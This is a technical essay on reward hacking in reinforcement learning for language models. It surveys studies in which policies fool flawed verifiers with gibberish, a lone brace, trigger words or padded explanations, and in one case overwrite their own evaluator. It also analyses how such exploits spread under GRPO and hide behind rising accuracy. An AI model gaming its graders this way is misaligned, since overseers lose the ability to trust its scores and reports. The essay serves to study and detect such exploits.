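### Why format gains can hide an exploit

A policy can learn a format quickly because the same change earns reward on almost every problem. Putting the final answer in a box helps in both algebra and geometry, while a new method of solving equations helps only on problems with equations. An exploit that depends on layout or a stock phrase also works across problems, so it can spread just as fast if the policy already produces the trigger occasionally. A steep rise in held-out accuracy in the first few dozen steps could come from learning the format or from learning an exploit.

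However, exploits don't always appear early. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in language-model judges. Policies began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never found the other two. The exploit that Huang and colleagues observed against their fine-tuned verifier increased sharply at around iteration 450. An early jump that turns out to be formatting therefore doesn't rule out exploits later in training.

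Comparing the reward with true accuracy doesn't immediately distinguish format learning from exploiting false positives, because both make the reward rise faster than true accuracy. Whether the reward exceeds true accuracy is more informative than how fast it rises. Without false positives, the measured score is a(1 − FN), where a is true accuracy and FN is the verifier's false-negative rate, so it can't exceed a. Format learning can raise the score as far as true accuracy, but only false positives can raise it further.

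An exploit can stay hidden for some time in the gap between measured and true accuracy. The policy in the earlier example solves half of its problems but scores 40 percent because the grader rejects a fifth of its correct answers. If it now gets 15 percent of its wrong answers accepted, it scores 47.5 percent. That is still below its true accuracy, so a team that knows its checker is strict could easily mistake the rise for better formatting.

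Reading the responses helps catch only crude exploits. A policy that has learned the required format ends its solutions in a uniform way, but a policy that has learned to hedge may do the same, so uniform endings don't show which of the two it learned. The policy that fooled Huang and colleagues' verifier was easier to catch because it submitted long stretches of gibberish or a single character, such as an opening brace.

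## Exploits that grow while real accuracy also rises

The policy that submitted gibberish to Huang and colleagues' verifier also improved its average accuracy on six math benchmarks, from 41.0 percent to 55.6 percent at its best checkpoint. Its accuracy then fell and the run collapsed. GRPO scores each problem's rollouts separately, so one batch can reinforce correct solutions to some problems and an exploit on others.

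### How one batch can teach both

The advantage of an accepted rollout depends only on how much of its group the verifier accepts. If that share is p, the advantage is

√((1 − p) / p)

which shrinks as acceptance becomes more common. The table applies this to groups of eight in which some rollouts use an exploit, and adds the advantages that an accurate verifier would have given.

| Group of eight | Exploit, flawed verifier | Correct rollout, flawed verifier | Exploit, accurate verifier | Correct rollout, accurate verifier |
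|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 exploit, 7 other failures | +2.65 | – | 0 | – |
| 1 exploit, 4 correct, 3 other failures | +0.77 | +0.77 | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| 1 exploit, 7 correct | 0 | 0 | −2.65 | +0.38 |
| 4 exploits, 4 correct | 0 | 0 | −1.00 | +1.00 |

On a problem that the policy can't solve, a lone exploiting rollout gets an advantage of 2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. An accurate verifier would reject all eight rollouts, and the policy would learn nothing from the group. If four other rollouts solve the problem correctly, the exploit's advantage drops to 0.77, and each correct solution gets the same. The policy therefore also gets better at solving the problem, though each solution gets a smaller advantage than it would under an accurate verifier.

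Training therefore reinforces the exploit most strongly on problems the policy can't solve, while the policy keeps learning to solve the rest correctly. Training on easy problems doesn't discourage the exploit either. With seven correct rollouts and one exploit, an accurate verifier would penalise the exploit heavily, but the flawed one gives all eight the same reward. The policy stops learning to solve a problem once every rollout that would otherwise fail uses the exploit. Half the answers may still be wrong, but the rewards are all equal, so the policy isn't updated.

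Dividing by the standard deviation increases this contrast, but the contrast would exist anyway. Without the division, the exploit's advantage would be 0.875 when it is the only accepted rollout and 0.375 when four correct rollouts are also accepted.

A large advantage matters only if the policy samples the exploit. If 2 percent of rollouts contain it, about 15 percent of groups of eight include at least one rollout with the exploit, but at 0.1 percent, fewer than 1 percent of groups do.

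Zhang counted such groups in the experiment with lenient code tests. Among groups in which at least one program passed, between 11.9 and 13.9 percent, depending on the model family, contained only programs that failed the stricter tests, so all the positive advantage in those groups went to suspect programs. These programs came mostly from the 77 of 250 training tasks that Zhang had flagged as leaky before training because some of the starting model's solutions passed the lenient tests but failed the strict ones. In the main model family, 45.9 percent of the rewarded programs on those tasks failed the stricter tests, compared with 2.1 percent on the other 173.

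### A verifier that failed after 450 iterations

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a two-stage verifier, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter language model rechecked answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. To improve this language model, they fine-tuned it on about 20,000 of its own judgements that agreed with GPT-4o's. On a fixed set of answers that the rule-based checker had not accepted, its recall rose from 49 to 62 percent and its precision from 68 to 73 percent.

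At each checkpoint, the team drew 1,000 training problems, had the policy answer them and asked GPT-4o to grade the answers. The verifier's rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's until about iteration 450, when the verifier's rose sharply. GPT-4o's rewards eventually fell steeply.

Up to that point, the run had looked healthy. At the best checkpoint, the policy scored 79.8 percent on MATH-500, up from 64.6, and 17.8 percent on AIME 2024, up from 0.3. Its average was also slightly above the 55.0 percent reached with rules alone. A team that stopped there would have had a good model and no reason to distrust the verifier.

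The close agreement with GPT-4o suggests that the exploit was rare while accuracy was climbing, so this is not a case of an exploit growing steadily throughout a successful run. But the policy gained more than 14 points while training against the same verifier it later fooled with a single brace, so the gain was not evidence that the verifier would hold up under further training.

The two rewards also separated on Skywork-OR1, a harder collection of mathematics problems, at around step 400. On a set of general science questions, they separated after about 200 steps, and the gap reached roughly 0.2. The problem was easier to see in the science run because the model scored 35.9 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, slightly below the starting model's 36.4. Training with rules alone had raised the score to 41.4 percent.

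### Slow growth under a weak medical judge

Mahmoud and colleagues saw exploitation grow more gradually, in medicine and science rather than mathematics. A language model judged each response against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as naming a particular symptom. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that the judge considered met.

To separate learning from exploitation, they looked at what the policy had gained since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. A criterion counts as newly credited if the judge credits it in the latest response but didn't credit it in the previous one to the same question. The exploitation rate is

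(weight of newly credited criteria that the reference panel rejects) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and a criterion counted as rejected only if all three rejected it, so the rate is a conservative estimate. Counting only new credits also excludes most of the errors the judge already made on the starting model.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the medical exploitation rate rose from 39 to 65 percent. Over the same period, the panel's score for the policy, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.246 to a peak of 0.379 and was 0.360 after 450 steps. In science, the exploitation rate rose from 63 to 75 percent and the panel's score from 0.302 to 0.353. By the panel's standards, the policy met more criteria, while a growing share of its newest credits was undeserved.

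The medical policy also improved on HealthBench, an outside benchmark of medical conversations with its own rubrics and a different grader. Its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. A team watching that curve could easily have attributed the small decline to noise. With the much stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the exploitation rate in medicine stayed between 15 and 21 percent and showed no upward trend.

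The rate is an imperfect measure of growth because it rises if undeserved credits become more common, but also if deserved ones become rarer. The panel's score had mostly stopped rising by step 250, so some of the later climb in the rate may reflect slowing progress. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each configuration only once, although policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar climb of about 25 points.

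The medical policies' higher panel scores show that they got better at satisfying the rubric, but their answers were rated worse overall. In ratings made without the rubric, the policy trained with the weak judge ended 2.26 points below the starting model on a seven-point scale of overall quality, and the one trained with the strong judge ended 0.95 points below. About 90 percent of the rubric weight rewarded including something, and less than 9 percent rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. In the strong-judge run, the one analysed in detail, responses became longer and contained more incorrect claims.

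### Which false positives stall or destroy learning

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted known flaws in an otherwise perfect verifier. The problems were sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and the main policies, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, began at roughly 20 percent accuracy. Each training step used newly generated sums, so they always measured true accuracy on problems the policy hadn't seen.

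Moderate random errors mostly slowed learning, but false positives that the policy could trigger did more damage. In one experiment, the verifier accepted any answer within a set relative distance of the correct one. By about step 50, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the policy gave. Because almost all rollouts earned the reward, the advantages vanished and true accuracy levelled off below the level reached with a clean verifier. Accuracy didn't collapse, because aiming for a close answer doesn't conflict with aiming for the exact one.

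In other experiments, the verifier accepted any response that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy learned to open with it and then work through the sum, mostly correctly. Gupta and Joshi report a final pass@1 of 64.3 percent, about three times the starting level. When the word was "python", pass@1 fell to 0.6 percent. The policy wrote what looked like a Python script and then an invented output. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637. Writing Python without running it had helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, because the outputs it predicted were often right, but here the practice replaced working arithmetic with made-up numbers.

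Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage. They compute each response's advantage as an accurate verifier would have assigned it, then average over the responses that contain the trigger:

C(t) = (1 / |S_t|) × Σ A*(y_i)

S_t is the set of responses containing trigger t, and A*(y_i) is the accurate advantage of response y_i. Suppose two of four responses are correct, so each correct response has an accurate advantage of +1 and each wrong one has −1. A phrase in both correct responses and one wrong one has a conditional advantage of (1 + 1 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.33, while a phrase found only in wrong responses has −1.

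They then trained a separate policy for each of several three-token trigger phrases. The outcome depended on the conditional advantage and on how often the phrase appeared at the start.

| | Positive conditional advantage | Negative conditional advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Common at the start | The trigger spreads and accuracy levels off | The trigger spreads and accuracy collapses |
| Rare at the start | The trigger can still spread, and accuracy levels off | The trigger fades and does little harm |

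A rare trigger with a positive conditional advantage is the most relevant case for a team watching accuracy, because real progress can help the exploit get started. Correct answers tend to contain the trigger, so ordinary learning at first makes it more common. Once it is common, the verifier also accepts the wrong answers that contain it.

The verifier's initial error rate predicted the outcome of training poorly. When the team halved the accepted range around the correct answer, keeping only the part above or below it, the verifier made fewer errors at the start but training ended worse, especially for OLMo. A one-sided range seems to push the policy towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

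Another experiment replaced the flawed verifier with an accurate one at regular intervals. In the runs that had levelled off, using the accurate verifier for one step in ten mostly restored normal learning, though with a delay. In most cases, however, the policy kept the trigger and combined it with correct reasoning, and the flawed verifier still eventually accepted nearly all of its wrong answers. A policy can therefore solve almost as many problems as one trained with only an accurate verifier and still have fully learned the exploit.

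### Wrong answers that pass on many problems

Some exploits, such as the word "Certainly", work on every problem, while others work on only a few. In their multiplication experiment, Li and colleagues had a small transformer answer 64 problems, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9, each with one of 100 two-digit strings. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct string and one wrong string. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong string while keeping the number of accepted errors the same.

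The hack fraction is the share of answers that are wrong but rewarded, calculated for each problem and then averaged. The starting model had a true accuracy of 0.441 and a hack fraction of 0.128. When each problem had its own accepted wrong string, training reduced the hack fraction to 0.025. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong string, true accuracy rose to 0.840 and the hack fraction ended at 0.160. The mean change in hack fraction was +0.028, less than its standard error of 0.050. The ten runs ended with hack fractions between 0.02 and 0.56, and their median of 0.11 was below the starting value.

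Accepted wrong answers can become more common even when the hack fraction stays steady. The verifier accepted about 47.5 percent of all answers before training and nearly 100 percent afterwards. Subtracting true accuracy from each figure gives the share of all answers that were wrong but accepted, which rose from about 3 percent to 16 percent. Even in a typical run, it reached about 11 percent. The policy gave accepted wrong answers several times as often because training rewarded them, so they count as a verifier exploit by the definition used here. They increased roughly in step with the correct answers.

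Small changes to training upset this balance. With triple the learning rate, the hack fraction rose in all ten runs, by an average of 0.600. The verifier still accepted nearly every answer, which implies a true accuracy of about 27 percent, well below where it started. Training with sampled groups of eight, as GRPO does, raised the hack fraction by 0.663.

Sharing matters because all the problems update the same network. Suppose the policy gives a particular wrong string equally often on every problem, and the verifier accepts a fraction V of its answers throughout. Before any division by the standard deviation, the string's advantage is 1 − V on a problem that accepts it and −V on one that rejects it. If a fraction u of the problems accept it, the average push is

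u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

Training always raises the probability of a string that the verifier accepts on every problem. A string that it accepts on a quarter of the problems becomes more likely only while the verifier accepts less than a quarter of the policy's answers. Once the policy improves past that rate, training makes the string less likely, so such an exploit can spread early in training and fade later.

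When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems that accepted the string no longer had an effect, which confirmed that sharing the network was responsible. The formula is only a rough guide, since other interactions between problems were about as strong in their measurements. The experiment shows that an exploit and true accuracy can rise together, but it has no held-out curve because the model trained and was scored on the same 64 problems.

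### When false positives stay harmless

Zhang's code experiment is the best evidence that a leaky verifier need not do noticeable harm. Lenient tests raised training reward by 8.37 points but lowered scores on held-out tasks by only 0.20 points. With five seeds per group, Zhang could rule out a held-out gap above 0.75 points with 95 percent confidence. The share of rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests rose only slightly, from 14.5 percent in the first quarter of training to 15.2 percent in the last.

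Zhang trained two of the three model families for 800 steps, twice the original length, and again saw no growth in groups whose only passing programs failed the stricter tests. The evidence is strong for the DeepSeek model but weaker for the Llama model, where the experiment would have missed a rise of about four points roughly 63 percent of the time.

This is compatible with the group example. More than one group in ten gave all its positive advantage to suspect programs, but what those groups reinforced was of little use on other tasks. A wrong program passes because the three or so tests for its task happen to miss its bug, and the same bug earns no reward on the next task. On the task that produced the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the policy hadn't settled on one wrong program even there.

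Exploits also had little room to grow. On tasks where every starting-model solution that passed the lenient tests had failed the stricter ones, 94.6 percent of the accepted programs in groups with mixed rewards were already suspect. On most other tasks, the lenient tests had no known hole to exploit. Where correct and suspect programs both passed, they earned the same reward, so the reward gave GRPO no basis for favoring the suspect ones.

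The reward figures also overstate how often wrong programs were rewarded. Zhang audited all 2,821 suspect programs from the main family and could confirm only 47.6 percent as wrong. Many of the others failed the stricter tests because of flaws in the tests, such as invalid inputs or arbitrary conventions.

Li and colleagues hypothesize that their results could explain why Zhang saw no growth, since errors tied to single tasks resemble wrong strings that a verifier accepts on few problems. Nobody has tested this on Zhang's models.

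False positives therefore seem least dangerous when each works on only one problem and shares nothing with the others. Errors that the policy cannot trigger reliably are also safer. Gupta and Joshi note that the policy did not exploit a trigger that fooled Egashira and colleagues' verifier only half the time.

Some verifier flaws look harmless only because the policy hasn't found them yet. Huang and colleagues saw no sign of exploitation when they used a 1.5-billion-parameter model as a verifier before fine-tuning it. But when they attacked it directly with empty symbols such as a lone brace, a trick that works on any problem, it accepted them 23.6 percent of the time. They suspect that their policies were too weak to discover the trick. If so, a stronger policy might exploit the same verifier.

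### What held-out accuracy would reveal

In the multiplication experiment with one shared wrong string, an evaluation grader with the verifier's flaw would mark the exploit as correct, and measured accuracy would rise from 47.5 to 100 percent. True accuracy rose from 44.1 to 84.0 percent, so about a quarter of the measured gain would come from wrong answers. Huang and colleagues could see their run fail because they scored the benchmarks with a separate script, which gave no credit for braces or gibberish. If they had scored the benchmarks with the fine-tuned verifier too, the failure might have looked like a large improvement.

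A separate grader can share a flaw in a less obvious way. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel corrected the weak judge's mistakes but used the same rubric, so the panel's score rose while overall quality fell. In mathematics, the judge and the panel would both use the same reference answer, and neither would mark down a right answer reached by invalid reasoning.

An easy benchmark would reveal little about an exploit, even with a flawed grader. The policy in Huang and colleagues' exploited run scored 93.0 percent on GSM8K at its best checkpoint, so a grader that accepted every wrong answer could have added only 7 points. A benchmark with small whole-number answers would also hide a habit of approximating long decimals to within 10 percent. If the correct answer is 7, for example, no other whole number is within 10 percent of it.

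Zhang's results suggest that the damage can be equally local. In the main model family, training on lenient tests left the policy 1.60 points behind on the 47 held-out tasks whose own lenient tests were leaky, but only 0.03 points behind on the other 81. A benchmark containing only tasks like those 81 would have shown almost no gap. The evidence is weak because the difference on leaky tasks was reversed in the DeepSeek family.

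An exploit can limit how much a policy's score improves without making it fall. In each of these comparisons, the policy improved on its starting point but ended with a lower score than a similar policy trained with a better reward.

| Experiment and measure | Start | With the exploited reward | With the better reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, Skywork-OR1, average of six benchmarks | 41.0% | 55.5% (best checkpoint) | 58.7% (rules only, best checkpoint) |
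| Egashira and colleagues, "Certainly", true accuracy | about 20% | 64.3% | 85.6% (clean verifier) |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, HealthBench | 0.214 | 0.277 | 0.316 (stronger judge) |
| Li and colleagues, true accuracy | 44.1% | 84.0% (one shared wrong string) | 97.4% (a different wrong string per problem) |

Some of the better rewards were also imperfect. Li and colleagues' two verifiers even accepted the same number of wrong answers. A team with only the exploited run would see a curve that climbs and then flattens, as healthy runs' curves also do, and would have no way of knowing that the policy could have reached higher accuracy.

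An early rise is even weaker evidence, because training can go wrong late. Besides the runs that failed after 200 to 450 steps, Gupta and Joshi describe a logic checker whose reward began to drift from true performance at about step 250, even though the checker was a deterministic program rather than a language model. In another study they cover, a policy that could overwrite its own evaluator tried to do so, failed and stopped trying for a while. It later succeeded, and by the end it was hacking 99.9 percent of the time and solving 1.2 percent of its tasks.

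A full training run can finish without trouble even when its verifier is exploitable. In one experiment from the same survey, ten runs on MATH used the same language-model judge and differed only in their random seeds. Five collapsed, mostly into empty responses that the judge accepted, and the other five did not.

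## Right answers reached by invalid reasoning

The mathematical exploits described so far all get wrong answers accepted, so a perfect answer checker would stop them. But even a perfect checker would accept a right answer that the policy guessed, memorized or reached by invalid reasoning. True accuracy depends only on final answers, so it also counts these responses as successes, as would people labelling the answers by hand.

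### Two errors that cancel

The earlier problem was to count the integers n greater than 1 for which 2^24 is a perfect nth power. Suppose four of eight rollouts box the right answer, 7.

| Rollouts | Working | Boxed answer | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | List the seven divisors of 24 above 1 | 7 | +1 |
| 1 | Lists the divisors of 24 below 24 | 7 | +1 |
| 1 | Tries a few cases, gets lost, then states 7 | 7 | +1 |
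| 1 | Uses the right method but misses a divisor | 6 | −1 |
| 3 | Use a wrong method | Other numbers | −1 |

The checker grades every answer correctly here. Four of the eight rollouts reach the right answer, so true accuracy is 50 percent, but only two of the eight derive it. GRPO gives all four right answers the same credit and penalises the rollout that used the right method but made an error.

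The rollout that lists the divisors below 24 includes 1, which the question excludes, and leaves out 24, although 2^24 is the 24th power of 2. These two mistakes cancel for any exponent, so the method gets the right count on every problem of this kind, both in training and on a held-out benchmark. It fails only when the question changes, for example to the sum of the values of n, for which it would give 36 instead of 59.

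### How common flawed solutions are

Researchers noticed this problem before RLVR. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), the paper on Google's Minerva model, reports a manual check of the model's correct answers on MATH. An estimated 8 percent rested on incomplete or incorrect reasoning, rising to 30 percent at the hardest of the five difficulty levels.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, made a similar count for a model trained with an answer-only reward. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 200 steps, then sampled four responses to each of 170 problems from AIME 2024, MATH-500, AMC and OlympiadBench. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of the ways flawed reasoning had led to right answers. Four annotators with training in advanced mathematics then checked and classified the responses. They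 labeled the reasoning as flawed in 152 of the 403 correct answers (38 percent).

Some of these flaws are minor. The largest group in the team's breakdown, 34 of the 131 cases, failed to check a precondition, for example by dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. Another 15 contained errors that couldn't affect the result, such as finding −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value. The team worried most about the 21 "Miracle Steps", roughly one in twenty correct answers, in which a solution jumps to a correct result that nothing before it supports. In one example, the model had to find all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation. After two failed guesses, it wrote down the right pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without deriving it. It checked the pair only for n = 1, then declared it the only solution.

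To find out where such answers come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without showing its working and collected its 64 most likely answers. The correct one was among them for 83 percent of the problems with Miracle Steps and 63 percent of those with other flaws. They suspect that the model had memorised answers, but acknowledge that the evidence is only a correlation. The test is also lenient, because 64 candidates can include many near misses. For an AIME problem with the answer 809, the candidates included 807, 808 and 810.

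In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) asked larger models for full proofs for recent competition problems. Former olympiad contestants and finalists in national selections graded the proofs in responses that had the correct final answer. Counting only answers with valid proofs lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 8 percent and OpenAI o3's by almost 30 percent, although their final-answer scores were similar. Models with similar benchmark scores can therefore differ greatly in how often they can justify their answers.

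### Rewarding the working as well

Mang and colleagues next replaced the answer reward with a score for the whole solution. Gemini wrote a ten-point marking scheme for each training problem, and a model with 4 billion parameters learned to apply it. Gemini then judged the trained policies' solutions and found 50 Miracle Steps under the new reward, compared with 175 under the old one. On AIME 2024, the chance that at least one of 1,024 attempts had both a right answer and reasoning that Gemini accepted rose from 26.7 to 62.6 percent. When only the answer had to be right, the increase was about 26 points instead of 36.

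The annotators' labels show a smaller change in the quality of the reasoning.

| | Trained on answers | Trained on marking schemes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers checked | 403 | 457 |
| Sound, according to annotators | 251 (62%) | 304 (67%) |
| Flawed, according to annotators | 152 (38%) | 153 (33%) |
| Flawed, according to Gemini | 185 (46%) | 204 (45%) |

The new reward produced more correct answers and more sound solutions, but the share of flawed solutions fell by only about four points, which could be due to chance in a sample of this size. The count of Miracle Steps also excluded flawed solutions that Gemini had given full marks, which a marking scheme can't discourage.

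Gemini's verdicts are less reliable than Mang and colleagues suggest. They write that it very rarely calls a sound solution flawed, but the 98.1 percent precision they cite is for solutions it judged sound. The annotators disagreed with 93 (24 percent) of its 388 verdicts that a solution was flawed.

Rewarding reasoning adds another verifier that a policy can exploit. In Mang and colleagues' tests, 17.6 percent of the solutions that the scoring model gave full marks were flawed. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained against a model that scores individual steps. The policy lost 43 percent of its gain in reward when researchers rephrased its responses, so it had partly learned a writing style. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a comparison on small models, the best mix of step and answer rewards reached only 0.60 on a measure of logically valid reasoning.

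### Listing labels instead of finding a rule

When the answer has to be a general rule, a checker can test it without judging the reasoning. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles about trains that go east or west. A model is given each train's direction and the features of its cars, and has to write a rule that explains the directions. In the simplest case, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is that trains with a red car go east. But the checker tests only whether an answer gives the right direction for each train, so "train0 goes east, train1 goes west" also passes.

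Helff and colleagues expose such lists by renaming the trains and cars while keeping colours and other features the same. If train0 becomes t1 and train1 becomes t2, the red-car rule still labels both trains correctly, but the list fails because it refers to names that no longer exist. The test applies one answer to both versions of the puzzle, so it needs neither a second response nor access to the model's reasoning. It also catches disguised lists, such as a "rule" that a train goes east if it contains one of ten named cars. It wouldn't catch an overfitted rule that identifies each train by its features, because renaming doesn't change them.

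GPT-5 Nano listed labels on 184 (74 percent) of the 250 hardest tasks, while the full GPT-5 did so on one. GPT-5 Mini never did so at low reasoning effort but did on more than 80 of 1,000 tasks at high effort. None of the models trained without RLVR produced a list. That comparison can't establish that RLVR caused the behavior, because OpenAI's training methods are not public and two of the three RLVR-trained OLMo models produced no lists either. The third, OLMo 3.1 32B, had trained for longer than its predecessor and produced 13 lists.

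Helff and colleagues provide stronger evidence from a controlled experiment, in which they trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model twice and changed only the checker. In the run with the original checker, which is the logic example mentioned earlier, the reward kept climbing after about step 250 while the score on renamed puzzles levelled off. By step 500, the two were about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. In the other run, the checker rewarded answers for passing the renamed version, and no gap appeared.

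This check doesn't carry over directly to mathematics, and Helff and colleagues leave open whether their findings do. A better checker can reject a list of labels because it is the wrong kind of answer, but 7 is the right answer to the divisor problem however the policy found it, even if n is renamed to k.

### A task with computable reasons

Someone has to judge whether the argument in an ordinary mathematical solution is valid. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a program can compute the right reasons exactly. Access-control rules allow or block a request based on ten features, such as the tool requested and the user's role. The language model has to explain a decision by naming the features behind it. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so the program can find every minimal set of features that settles the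 decision.

The true reward combines precision, the share of cited features that matter, with recall, the share of a minimal reason that the explanation covers. Suppose three features determine a decision, and the model cites those three and five others. Recall is 1 and precision is 0.375, which gives a combined score of 0.55. A weaker verifier that checks only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision would give the same explanation a perfect score.

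The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model against this weaker verifier, and the model learned to pad its explanations. On 96 held-out cases, the verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true reward raised that reward to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another.

A separate run rewarded only the right decision, a setup closer to answer-only RLVR. The reward reached 1.000 almost at once, and 137 of the 150 training steps provided no learning signal. The true reward ended at 0.714, too close to its starting value to count as a decline. Rewarding only the decision didn't measurably worsen the reasons, but it stopped them from improving.

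The task differs from mathematics in important ways. The model explains a choice between two options that it nearly always gets right, whereas a mathematics policy has to work out its answer. Its explanation is also a set of features rather than a chain of dependent steps. The damage also varied between implementations. The padded model ended 0.218 below the one trained on the true reward in the original, but only 0.017 to 0.096 below it in the second.

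One result directly relevant to held-out scores came when the team tested its models on real access rules. The padded explanations had the highest average score, 0.779, because citing nearly everything happened to score well there. The differences between models were within the margin of error, but the score did not reveal the padding.

### The case that answer-only rewards improve reasoning

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu et al., 2025) argues that rewarding right answers also makes the reasoning sounder. Sound arguments lead to right answers more often than flawed ones do, so the reward should favour sound arguments.

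Let c be the share of rollouts with sound reasoning, α the chance that a sound rollout gets the right answer, and β the chance that a flawed one does. If σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the average advantages in a large group are

sound: (1 − c)(α − β) / σ

flawed: −c(α − β) / σ

Training therefore favours sound reasoning whenever α is larger than β. With c = 0.3, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the average advantage is +1.00 for sound rollouts and −0.43 for flawed ones.

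But that second average includes all the flawed rollouts that get the answer wrong. A flawed rollout that gets the answer right has an advantage of +1.20, the same as a sound rollout that gets it right. Training reinforces any method whose success rate is above the group's average, and listing the divisors below 24 always succeeds. Wen and colleagues expect β to fall during training, though they acknowledge that training can reinforce flawed habits that happen to produce right answers. Among flawed rollouts, however, the update reinforces those that reach the right answer, which should push β up.

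They also tested their claim with CoT-Pass@K, a stricter version of pass@k. It is the chance that at least one of K responses has both a right answer and a valid chain of thought, the written reasoning before the answer. For the eight rollouts in the divisor example, ordinary pass@4 is 99 percent and CoT-Pass@4 is 79 percent.

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had trained from it with RLVR. On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, the trained model stayed well ahead on the stricter score at every K up to 1,024. The base model often reached right answers by poor arguments. In a problem about a rhombus with its corners on a hyperbola, it assumed the rhombus was a square and still got the right answer, 480. The trained model's advantage was less clear on MATH-500 and AMC, and it had no advantage on MinervaMath, which includes many physics problems.

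In one training run, the share of correct answers with valid reasoning rose from the first steps. But after 180 steps, the policy answered most of the easier training problems correctly almost every time, while a substantial share of those solutions still had flawed reasoning. On the harder problems, accuracy rose faster than the share of correct answers with valid reasoning.

### How reliable the judge was

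These results depend on DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model used to judge each solution three times. Wen and colleagues checked some difficult cases by hand but don't report how often its verdicts matched human ones. Their case studies are of flawed solutions from the base model, so they don't show how often the judge passes flawed solutions from the trained model.

Dekoninck and colleagues tested what appears to be the same judge on 292 human-graded proofs, and it judged 70.7 percent of them correctly. Only 36 percent of the proofs were correct, so rejecting every proof would have scored 64 percent. Human graders agreed with each other 90.4 percent of the time. The judge may do better on AIME solutions than on full competition proofs, but repeated checks are unlikely to fix its errors. Wen and colleagues reason that requiring three favourable verdicts makes false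 acceptances exponentially rarer, but this holds only if the errors are independent. A majority vote over five verdicts raised accuracy on the proofs only to 71.3 percent, so the judge mostly repeated its mistakes.

Even a good judge can give misleading results at large K, because a problem counts as solved if the judge accepts a single solution. In Mang and colleagues' study, Gemini passed about 3 percent of the solutions that annotators considered flawed. Suppose a judge makes such errors independently at that rate, and the base model reaches the right answer to a problem by flawed reasoning in 5 of 1,024 attempts. The judge has a 14 percent chance of passing at least one of them. If the trained model reaches the right answer by flawed reasoning in 500 attempts, the judge is almost certain to pass at least one. CoT-Pass@1024 would then show a large gain on such problems, although neither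 model had produced a sound solution. The same weakness affects Mang and colleagues' figures for 1,024 attempts. The rising share of correct answers with valid reasoning avoids this problem, so it is better evidence for Wen and colleagues' claim, though it still relies on the same judge.

Other studies find less consistent improvement. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) reports that RLVR made the steps in solutions to grade-school problems more coherent, especially on newly solved problems, but warns that coherent steps need not form a valid argument. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026), GPT-5-mini scored the reasoning behind correct answers. For problems the study calls unlearnable, these scores stayed low throughout training.

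Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. They cut the reasoning short at each point and measured how much the probability of the final answer changed. Across 40 tasks, RLVR improved accuracy, but on 19 of them the answer depended less on the reasoning after training. They also removed the answer from the reasoning and tested whether another model could recover it without seeing the question. On tasks where the reasoning scored poorly on both tests, training the model to answer directly worked about as well.

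A low score on these tests doesn't mean the reasoning is invalid, since a model could settle on an answer and then write a correct proof of it. The tasks that Yu and colleagues identified as the worst cases were mostly logic and matrix puzzles. On a geometry task, the reasoning became more important. When they added a reward for either property, both generally improved and accuracy stayed about the same.

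### Whether it counts as an exploit

Gupta and Joshi point out that the designer has to choose what the reward should measure. A correct answer with flawed working is a success if the goal is the right answer, and a rise in held-out accuracy that includes such responses is then real. The same response is a false positive if the goal is a valid derivation. By that standard, even a perfect answer checker would have given Mang and colleagues' answer-trained model a wrong-but-rewarded share of 38 percent.

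These false positives count as a verifier exploit only if training made them more frequent, which can happen even if Wen and colleagues are right. Suppose correct answers rise from 20 to 60 percent of all responses, while the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning falls from a half to a third. The reasoning behind correct answers has improved on average, but flawed solutions with correct answers have doubled, from 10 to 20 percent of all responses.

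Someone who needs only a number and can check it independently loses little if the working is wrong. A student learning the method needs a valid derivation, as does anyone who relies on the model for problems whose answers nobody knows yet.

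## Control runs and fresh problems

An accuracy curve alone can't distinguish new ability from elicitation, recall or better formatting, but a further measurement often can, because these explanations predict different results. The table shows what to expect if one explanation accounted for the whole gain. The last column covers a verifier exploit that the evaluation grader also accepts.

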